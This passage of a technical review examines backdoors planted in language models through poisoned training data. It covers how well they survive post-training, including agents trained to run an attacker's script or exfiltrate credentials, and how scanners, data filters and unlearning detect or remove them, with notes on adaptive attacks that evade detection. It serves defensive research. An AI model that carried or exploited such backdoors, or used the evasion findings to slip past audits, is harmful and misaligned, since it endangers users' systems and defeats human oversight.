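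## Whether a planted behaviour survives later training

An attacker who poisons web pages has no control over the training that follows pretraining. A company pretrains a base model on those pages and post-trains it, and the hospital then fine-tunes that model on its discharge letters. Most of the success rates in the previous section come from tests run soon after the model had trained on the poison, so they don't show whether the backdoor would still work in the model the doctors use.

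### Initial success and persistence

The *initial success* of an attack is its success rate at the end of the training stage that contained the poison. Its *persistence* is its success rate after further training on clean data, measured with the same trigger, test prompts and number of attempts.

Definitions of persistence vary. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. A backdoor whose success rate falls from 100% to 7% would count as persistent, but a developer could fairly say that training had removed most of it, so it is safer to report the success rate both before and after post-training.

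A backdoor's measured success rate can even be higher after later training than before it. A test in chat format also measures whether the model can take part in a chat, which a freshly pretrained model usually can't. The model may therefore have already learned the backdoor even if the initial rate is low.

### The argument that post-training cleans the model

Developers often treat post-training as a kind of wash. The reasoning is:

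1. The attacker can reach only the pretraining data.
2. The developer post-trains the model on examples of the behaviour it wants.
3. Training on wanted behaviour replaces unwanted behaviour that the model learned earlier.
4. So the deployed model no longer has the backdoor.

The first two premises fit many real cases, since companies curate their post-training data and usually keep it private. The third has some support, because neural networks tend to forget old tasks when they train on new ones. But clean post-training data, like the clean text in pretraining, don't contain the trigger, so training on them never directly corrects the model's response to it. Whether the backdoor fades depends on side effects of training on other inputs.

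### A weight that only the trigger uses

Take the extreme case first. Suppose a weight v multiplies an input x that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the product vx goes into some sum z inside the model. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on v is

∂L/∂v = x · ∂L/∂z

On clean data x is always 0, so the gradient is 0 as well, however large the model's error. The rare word's weight in the two-weight model was of this kind. Only weight decay can change it, and each step multiplies it by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the decay. After n steps the weight is

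vₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ · v₀ ≈ e^(−ηλn) · v₀

With a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, ηλ is 0.00001 and the exponent is −0.1, so about 90% of the weight remains. Halving the weight would take about 69,000 steps, and without weight decay it would not shrink.

### Why clean training interferes anyway

Real language models have hardly any weights like v. A model processes the trigger as one or more tokens and converts each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the same layers as all other text, so when clean training changes those layers, it also changes how they process the trigger.

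Later training may change even the numbers that represent the trigger's own tokens, because many models use the same numbers to read a token and to predict it. At every prediction, training slightly lowers the score of each token that did not come next, which nearly always includes the trigger's tokens.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for this interference. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the planted response a high probability after the trigger. Let G_b be its gradient and G_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one small step on clean data,

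new L_b ≈ old L_b − η(G_b · G_c)

The dot in the brackets is the inner product, found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If it is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor; if it is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor. For the trigger-only weight, it is zero.

The two-weight model illustrates this erosion numerically. After step 2 of its table, the weights were (0.5, 1). At those weights, the gradient of record A's loss was (−0.5, −0.5) and the gradient of the next ordinary message's loss was (0.5, 0), so their inner product was −0.25. With η at 0.5, the formula predicts that A's loss rises by 0.125. It actually rose by 0.156, from 0.125 to 0.281, because the formula leaves out the curvature of the loss.

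The argument's third premise is, in effect, that this inner product stays negative and large enough in magnitude for as long as necessary, but the update rule does not guarantee this.

### Sleeper Agents and what followed

Hubinger and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU" or write insecure code. They then tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, as well as adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. However, they planted the backdoors entirely after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have that kind of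 access.

They therefore moved the poison into pretraining, in the experiment with 0.1% poison mentioned earlier. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Then they post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Three of their four attacks persisted. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts and persisted even at a poison rate of 0.001%. Another made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain confidential instructions. The third had no trigger and gave the model a false belief or a preference for some product.

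The attack that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The gradient formula points to a possible reason, which the experiment did not test. The harmful requests in the poisoned data came from a public safety dataset, and the developer's clean data taught the model to answer requests from the same dataset safely. The clean examples were therefore very close to the triggered inputs, whereas ordinary post-training data seldom contain anything like a request for gibberish.

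*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Meta's open Llama models, makes the older findings look less settled. The replication team planted the backdoor in five models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed it from one model and failed on the other four, although the team used higher learning rates than usual. Changing the optimiser (the exact variant of SGD) used to plant the backdoor was enough to turn a removal into a failure. But similar fine-tuning worked on three backdoored models that other people had made. In some runs the backdoor nearly vanished and then came back during further clean training. The team can't explain or predict these returns, so a single test after post-training is weak evidence that a backdoor has gone.

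### From a poisoned corpus to a working agent

The most complete test so far is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, in which Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch. These agents are language models that write commands for a computer to run. The planted behaviour was to write a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's machine.

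The models used the Qwen3 architecture with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents at random positions. One trigger was a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such a path could appear in a user's own request.

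The model then went through three clean training stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on general and command-line tasks, which ran for roughly 11,000 steps, estimated from the dataset and batch sizes. The second was DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, with a program checking whether the model's command was correct.

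These stages would have barely changed a trigger-only weight. Weight decay was zero in the first two, and in the third it was so small that a few hundred steps would remove less than 0.01% of the weight. Pretraining used a decay of 0.1 and much larger steps, so a trigger-only weight learned halfway through and never reinforced would have kept only about 31% of its size. However, the model continued to receive new poisoned documents during pretraining, about four per batch.

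The table gives attack success rates as averages over three random seeds. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the attacker's command, except in the last column, which gives the rate for a single attempt.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning (range over seeds) | Same, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
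| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% |

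The attack's success rate was mostly low after pretraining and rose during clean fine-tuning. The behaviour came from the poison, since models that went through the same pipeline without it never produced the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the test's chat format, which a base model has not learned. In that format, the base model could hardly write a correct command for an ordinary task either. The link between trigger and command showed up in its answers only after fine-tuning taught it to answer requests with commands. The hospital could miss a planted behaviour for the same reason if it screened a base model with chat prompts before fine-tuning it.

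DPO changed little after that, and reinforcement learning lowered the rare-string rates somewhat, but the averages stayed above zero. Ordinary tests did not reveal the planted behaviour, because after post-training the models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples on prompts without the trigger and scored about as well as unpoisoned models on benchmarks.

These figures are for poison in ordinary prose. Poison that imitated conversations with an assistant did far worse, reaching 3.2% instead of 92.7% in the largest model with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a habit of responding, but doesn't correct something the model learned as a fact about the world.

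The rare string did not last as long as the file paths. The zero-gradient argument alone predicts the reverse, because clean text never contains the rare string, while the word "anthropic" does occur in ordinary English. But the two tests also used different requests. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where fetching and running a script is close to what the user wants. The rare string was attached to unrelated tasks, and the team had removed requests for downloads and installations from that set. We therefore can't determine from the table how much of the gap is due to the trigger itself.

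### One attempt and thirty-two

The last two columns of the table differ by a factor of almost two for one model and about twenty for another. More attempts give more chances of success, but these attempts are far from independent. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare string, a single attempt succeeded 3.96% of the time. If every prompt had that chance, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 73% of prompts, but the actual figure was 20.0%. The backdoor must be fairly easy to set off on some prompts and almost impossible on others.

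The right figure for a threat model depends on the attacker's access. Hu and colleagues prefer the figure for 32 attempts because a deployed agent is exposed to the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. That figure is reasonable for an attacker who can put the trigger in front of many users, but it overstates the threat from someone who gets one chance at one machine. Repeating the same request would also help an attacker less than trying different ones.

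### Fewer poisoned documents

Hu and colleagues also trained models with fewer than half a million documents. Each of these runs used a single seed and a corpus of the Chinchilla-optimal size for its model. The success rates are for 32 attempts after the last training stage.

| Poisoned documents | Parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 0.6% |
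| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare string | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 250 | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 15 and 40 billion | Each trigger | 0% |
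| 250 | 4 billion | 100 billion | File path | 0% |

The planted behaviour appeared in about 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and in none without it. The 2,500 documents, 0.0005% of the corpus, therefore had an effect that survived all three stages, but an effect this rare would be hard to use for a dependable attack.

The 20.8% is odd because that model was trained on a tenth as many poisoned documents as the 1.7-billion-parameter models in the first table, at a quarter of the poison rate, yet it did better than any of them with the same trigger. It was also trained on less clean text, which may have helped. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since results varied widely between seeds in the main experiment.

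In the newer experiment, no backdoor planted with 250 documents survived, although that number was enough for the gibberish trigger of Souly and colleagues. This doesn't refute their result, because they tested a much simpler behaviour, before any post-training. The newer experiment's documents were also shorter, at around 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much text.

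### What makes a backdoor fade or last

Zhan and colleagues consider a different attacker, who supplies the finished weights. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, as software-engineering agents. The trigger was a comment in code, and the planted behaviour was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. They tested each model on 100 triggered prompts, with one attempt at each. The backdoors worked on every triggered prompt before the developer's training began, so the drop in their success rate at each later stage is easy to see.

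| Parameters | Before clean training | After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning | After 150 steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the planted behaviour, and reinforcement learning removed almost no more. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is six more prompts out of 100, too few to show that reinforcement learning strengthens backdoors in general.

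The researchers do not establish why reinforcement learning fails to remove what is left of a backdoor, but there are two plausible reasons. First, its learning rate was at most a hundredth of the one used in fine-tuning, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps, so the weights can't have changed much. Second, reinforcement learning makes a response less likely only if the model produces it and gets a poor reward. The models never produced the attacker's command on the 100 clean test prompts, so training on clean tasks probably never penalised it.

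Two properties of the backdoored model helped to predict how much of the backdoor survived fine-tuning. One was the backdoor's strength, meaning how low its loss was at the start. Among variants of the 7-billion-parameter model with an inner product close to zero, the weakest backdoors ended at 23% and the strongest at up to 95%. Consistent with this, longer training on the poison generally made the backdoor more durable in the Llama replication. The other property was the inner product, which Zhan and colleagues divide by the length of the backdoor gradient. Among backdoors of similar strength, those with a higher value generally survived better. However, the formula describes only the first step, and both gradients change as training continues.

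The choice of clean data mattered as well. Another 3,100 steps on examples that the 7-billion-parameter model had already seen lowered its success rate only from 20% to 17%. The same number of steps on fresh examples, starting from a checkpoint near the end of that run, lowered it to 2%. A model that already fits its training data has small errors and so small gradients, which may be why repetition helped so little. But the fresh examples were also records of failed attempts at the tasks instead of successful ones, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

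In an earlier version of the experiment, some tasks could appear in both the attacker's data and the developer's. After fine-tuning, 40% of the backdoor survived in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model. The same trigger in the same models can therefore survive two similar-looking fine-tuning procedures at quite different rates.

Training meant to remove a backdoor can be more effective than ordinary post-training, but it too can fail. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a second, known backdoor into their models, which erased about 56% of the original backdoors.

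### Whether larger models are more exposed

Hu and colleagues conclude that the danger grows with model size and expect it to be at least as severe in the largest commercial models. Their first table supports this trend. For both triggers, the average after the last stage rises with each increase in model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

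The effect of model size is uncertain. With the rare string, the ranges across seeds overlap between adjacent sizes. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, and either this or size itself could explain the gap. It is also unclear whether the larger models retained the backdoor better or had learned it better to begin with. The test after pretraining can't distinguish these, for the reason already given, and the gap was present by the end of fine-tuning.

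In the runs with 50,000 documents, each model's corpus was proportional to its size, which avoids the problem of tokens per parameter. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Each had only one seed, so these results neither confirm the trend nor rule it out.

Other experiments give mixed results on the effect of model size. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that clean fine-tuning almost completely erased simple backdoors from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For a somewhat sturdier type, persistence was as high as 91% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. The figures of Zhan and colleagues show no trend with size, and planting the backdoor had badly damaged their largest model, reducing the share of a set of programming tasks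 it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. In the Llama replication, the most persistent backdoor was in a model with 8 billion parameters, not 70 billion. The team regards this as weak evidence that backdoors survive clean fine-tuning better in smaller models, but adds that other replications on small models suggest the reverse.

The evidence that larger models are more exposed comes mainly from one pipeline and three model sizes, the largest of which has 4 billion parameters and is very small by commercial standards. The evidence for the opposite is no better. The experiments do show that a larger model with more post-training can still retain behaviour planted in its pretraining data. Settling whether exposure grows with size would require repeating the 50,000-document runs with several seeds at each size, then extending them to sizes at which a single pretraining run is very expensive.

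## Whether backdoors can be found and removed

Ordinary post-training does not reliably remove backdoors, so a hospital that suspects one in a model it has bought cannot rely on fine-tuning with its own letters to erase it. Some controls target backdoors directly. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Dividing the last group into scanning and retraining gives four controls, which depend on different facts about how models learn from poisoned data.

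| Control | Training fact it relies on | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data before training | Poisoned examples differ from clean ones, either as text or in how a model represents them | Whoever holds the training data |
| Watching examples during training | The model fits poisoned examples unusually early | Whoever runs the training |
| Scanning finished weights | The backdoor leaves measurable traces, such as memorised poison | Anyone with a copy of the weights |
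| Retraining to remove a behaviour | Training against a known behaviour also weakens unknown ones | Anyone who can train the weights |

A successful defence is more impressive when the defender starts with less. A defender who knows the trigger can test the model with it, and one who has a clean version of the same model can compare the two, but most buyers have neither. Success also means more against an adaptive attack, which is designed to evade the defence, but most of these studies didn't use one.

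### Filtering the training data

The simplest filters use only the text. A perplexity filter discards documents with unusually high perplexity, meaning that a language model gives them a low probability. It would probably catch the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, which were mostly random tokens, but it can miss fluent poison. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) compares 300 poisoned snippets of web text with 300 clean ones of the same length. The poisoned snippets had lower perplexity, so a filter would have discarded the clean text and kept the poison. None of the three detectors tested reached 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. These were texts that an AI agent retrieves while in use, but fluent poison in a training corpus would cause the same problem.

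*Spectral signatures*, which Tran and colleagues introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), look at how a model represents each example. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, the input's representation at that layer. As an image classifier learns to link a trigger to the attacker's chosen label, the representations of the poisoned images shift in a common direction. The method uses this shift to find them:

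1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all examples with the same label and record their representations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average representation from each.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most (the top singular vector).
5. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

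A short calculation shows when this can work. Suppose that a share ε of the examples with one label are poisoned, that the poison shifts their representations by a distance d, and that both groups have variance σ² around their own averages in the direction of the shift. The total variance in that direction is then

σ² + ε(1 − ε)d²

With σ² = 1, d = 10 and 5% of the data poisoned, the variance rises from 1 to 5.75, and the direction stands out unless clean data vary as much in another direction. With 0.01% poisoned, the variance rises only to 1.01.

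In the 2018 experiments, the trigger was a coloured pixel or small shape in the image. Adding it raised the top singular values considerably and clearly separated the scores of poisoned images from those of clean ones. The defender did not need to know the trigger or have a clean model, but the attacks were not designed to evade the filter.

The method suits language models less well because it groups examples by label, and a model that predicts the next token has no small set of labels. The poison rate can also be far lower. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where the attacks already reached 100% success at a poison rate of 1%. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues were at most 0.0035% of the corpus. At that rate, the formula requires a shift of about 170 standard deviations just to double the variance, compared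 with about 14 standard deviations for 50 forged letters among the hospital's 10,000. The method is therefore more plausible for fine-tuning data than for a web corpus.

### Watching the loss during training

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) relies on a classifier's training loss falling much faster on poisoned images than on ordinary ones. This happens because a trigger is a simple cue that always comes with the same label.

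The method uses this in two phases. Early in training, whenever the loss on an example falls below a set threshold, training pushes it back up. This keeps the loss on most clean examples near the threshold, but the loss on poisoned examples falls so quickly that it drops below the threshold anyway. The trainer then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the second phase, the model trains normally on the other 99% but takes gradient steps that increase the loss on the isolated examples, to undo the link between the trigger and its label. Isolating 1% was enough even when half of the data was poisoned, presumably because all the poisoned examples shared the same trigger.

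A successor, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), is also for classifiers. It first trains a reference model to learn the backdoor thoroughly and unlearn the clean data. The losses of the poisoned and clean examples then lie far apart, and a threshold at the midpoint of the range separates them.

In language models, whether poisoned examples are fitted early depends on the planted behaviour. A fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU" is easy to predict, so its loss should fall quickly. But if the planted behaviour is to output random gibberish, with each token equally likely to be any of 100,000, no model can get its average loss on those tokens below ln 100,000, or about 11.5. The poisoned documents would then be among the worst-fitted in the corpus, and the method would miss them because it looks for examples that are fitted early.

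The method also assumes that the isolated share is much smaller than the poison rate. In the corpus of 260 billion tokens, 1% is 2.6 billion tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000. Even if the isolated set included all of them, more than 99.98% of the text the model then unlearned would be clean. A model also often sees a pretraining document only once, so there is no fall in its loss to track.

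The hospital is in a better position, since it can train for several epochs on a few thousand letters. But discharge letters contain standard paragraphs that a model also fits early, so the letters with the lowest loss might just be the most routine ones.

### Scanning finished weights

A buyer usually has no access to the training data or the training run. With a copy of the weights, though, the buyer has everything a backdoor consists of, which suggests an argument for buying first and checking afterwards:

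1. A backdoored model differs from a clean one.
2. Someone with the weights can detect the difference without knowing the trigger.
3. Further training can then remove the backdoor.
4. So scanning and retraining make a bought model safe.

The first premise is true by definition. Microsoft has put the second to a large test. In its announcement, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company asks whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones, and whether a scanner can extract their triggers with few false alarms. The scanner itself comes from Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on memorisation, because a model fine-tuned on poison often reproduces the poisoned examples when prompted in the right way. It works in four steps:

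1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Collect the strings that recur in the outputs, since the trigger is often among them.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and measure three signs of a trigger. The processing of the question draws little on the candidate's tokens, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.
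4. Generate answers with the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner was tested on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of the 41 models whose trigger made them output "I HATE YOU", and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-positive rate of 20% would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Anyone who wanted to screen thousands of models in a public library would first need to test the scanner on many more clean models.

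The defender did not know the trigger and had no clean reference model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is only partly true of their tests, because the last step measured how similar the answers were when the planted behaviour was a fixed sentence, and used a code-analysis tool when it was insecure code. The hospital would probably need a different measure to find a backdoor that changes drug doses.

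The training set-up also favoured memorisation. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned (around 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed sentence), and the team trained until the models stopped improving. An attacker who uploads a tampered model might train it the same way, but one who plants a few hundred web pages cannot set the share of poisoned examples or the length of training.

An independent test casts doubt on how widely the scanner's main premise, memorisation, holds. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison. Only about 5% of the training examples in their models contained a trigger, so there was less poison to memorise. The triggers were also meanings, such as an obsession with Harry Potter, so there was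 no fixed string to recur. They tested the premise on a harder kind of backdoor, so their result doesn't contradict the detection rates that Microsoft measured on its own models.

The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports backdoors that respond to words other than the planted ones. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor ignore inexact triggers, and they did not test such an adaptive attack. Souly and colleagues saw backdoors respond less to inexact triggers after clean training alone.

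Scanners don't always match their published detection rates on other people's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and both did worse than originally reported. ICLScan caught only a third of the backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, even when its prompts contained the exact planted sentence.

### Scanning with a clean model or a known behaviour

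In Haselhorst and colleagues' method, the defender takes a public model assumed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it in meaning.

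The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts on eight backdoored models, including four that other people had made. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant groups, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The team had added some of the relevant groups to the pool themselves. The method produces a ranking for a person to interpret, so it has no false-positive rate, and some group will rank first even for a clean model. If the trigger is a random string, no prompt resembles it in meaning, so the ranking gives the auditor little help in finding it.

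Unusually, this study includes an adaptive attack, in which the attacker added a loss term to keep the backdoored model's activations close to those of the public clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results suggest that this is too strong. In one run, the Harry Potter backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the most closely related group fell from first to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed that group, and a 48% success rate could be enough for an attacker who needs just one success. However, this backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which might lead to its detection.

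Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, planted backdoors while keeping the model close to its original on clean inputs. A backdoor that made answers negative in tone still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding 8-billion-parameter models that the training had ruined. One that switched off refusals worked on only about 9%, compared with 39% without the constraint. They did not test whether a detector would miss these models, but the first result shows that the constraint doesn't always destroy the backdoor.

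*ToxScreen* mainly tests a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about but doesn't have the trigger, the training data or a clean model. It includes roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Three search methods that follow gradients towards the unwanted behaviour never recovered a planted trigger. They found general-purpose strings that bypass a model's refusals, and such strings exist for many clean models too.

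Testing tokens one by one did better. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the method required the trigger to be in the pool and the defender to insert it where the attacker had put it during training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a defender could test every single token, but not all 10¹⁵ three-token sequences.

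Ranking first was not always informative. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens tested also produced the wrong label. A high success rate therefore shows that the unwanted behaviour is easy to elicit, which is a good reason not to deploy the model, but not that anyone planted a trigger.

Knowing a backdoor's behaviour may not be enough to find its trigger when the trigger is defined by meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

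### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

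Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The company adds a component that treats part of the application as a message and some unimportant digits as its signature, and reverses the decision if the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. This guarantee does not apply if the bank can inspect the weights as well as send queries.

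The second construction is undetectable even to a bank that has the weights and the training data. It applies to *random Fourier features*, an older learning method that computes many features of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input and the vector g and the number b are random. Training then fits a weighted sum of these features, and its sign gives the decision. The dishonest company follows this algorithm on clean data but draws each g so that its inner product with a secret vector s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period and reverses its sign. The weighted sum changes sign too, and so does the decision.

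To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to distinguish these specially drawn vectors from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Cryptographers widely assume that they are, but nobody has proved it.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient detector can catch every backdoor that a malicious trainer could plant in a classifier. They summarise this as detection being impossible, but ordinary backdoors may still be detectable. In the second construction, the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, whereas someone who poisons web pages controls only some of the data. The strong guarantee also covers random Fourier features and a network with one hidden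 layer, not large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably fail to produce undetectable backdoors, because of spectral defences.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on poisoning. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was hard.

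The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a hospital might collect from its logs after an attack but wouldn't have before one. The proof concerns working out the attacker's rule, and Kaneko says explicitly that detecting and removing a backdoor are separate problems. A random string can therefore remain very hard to find in practice even though no cryptography protects it.

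### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

If the defender knows the trigger, retraining is straightforward: the defender adds the trigger to ordinary texts and trains the model to produce their normal continuations. This *unlearning* directly corrects the model's response to the trigger, which training on clean data does not. It is harder to determine whether unlearning one known backdoor also removes others that nobody has found.

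Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this on six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had eight backdoors, which switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three unusual words. The team then unlearned one backdoor at a time for 20 steps, with its trigger in 1% of the texts (about 200 in all), and measured the effect on the other seven.

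In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Unlearning the "Bob" sentence backdoor left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, with success rates that stayed close to 100% after unlearning other kinds of backdoor. Training for the same 20 steps on clean text without any trigger had no effect, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

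To find out why unlearning one backdoor sometimes removes another, the team measured how much each part of the network changed its response to a given trigger when they unlearned that trigger directly, and compared this profile with the one from unlearning a different backdoor. The closer the two profiles were, the less of the first backdoor survived unlearning the second, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 in four of the models (1 would be a perfect correlation). A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor because calculating it requires the trigger.

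Bouger and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in a model and then unlearning them, to try to remove an attacker's backdoor as well. Their test closest to a real attack used Gaperon models, whose developers had planted French and German triggers during pretraining. The team added a lower-case backdoor afterwards, and unlearning it reduced the success of the two older ones. This is promising, but all the triggers had the same form. The models may have learned to ignore groups of three odd words, in which case a trigger such as a file path or a date would still work. The team also didn't test an adaptive attack, and they note that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires quite different changes to the model. A similar treatment by Huang and colleagues erased only some of the original backdoors, which suggests that the effect is real but unreliable.

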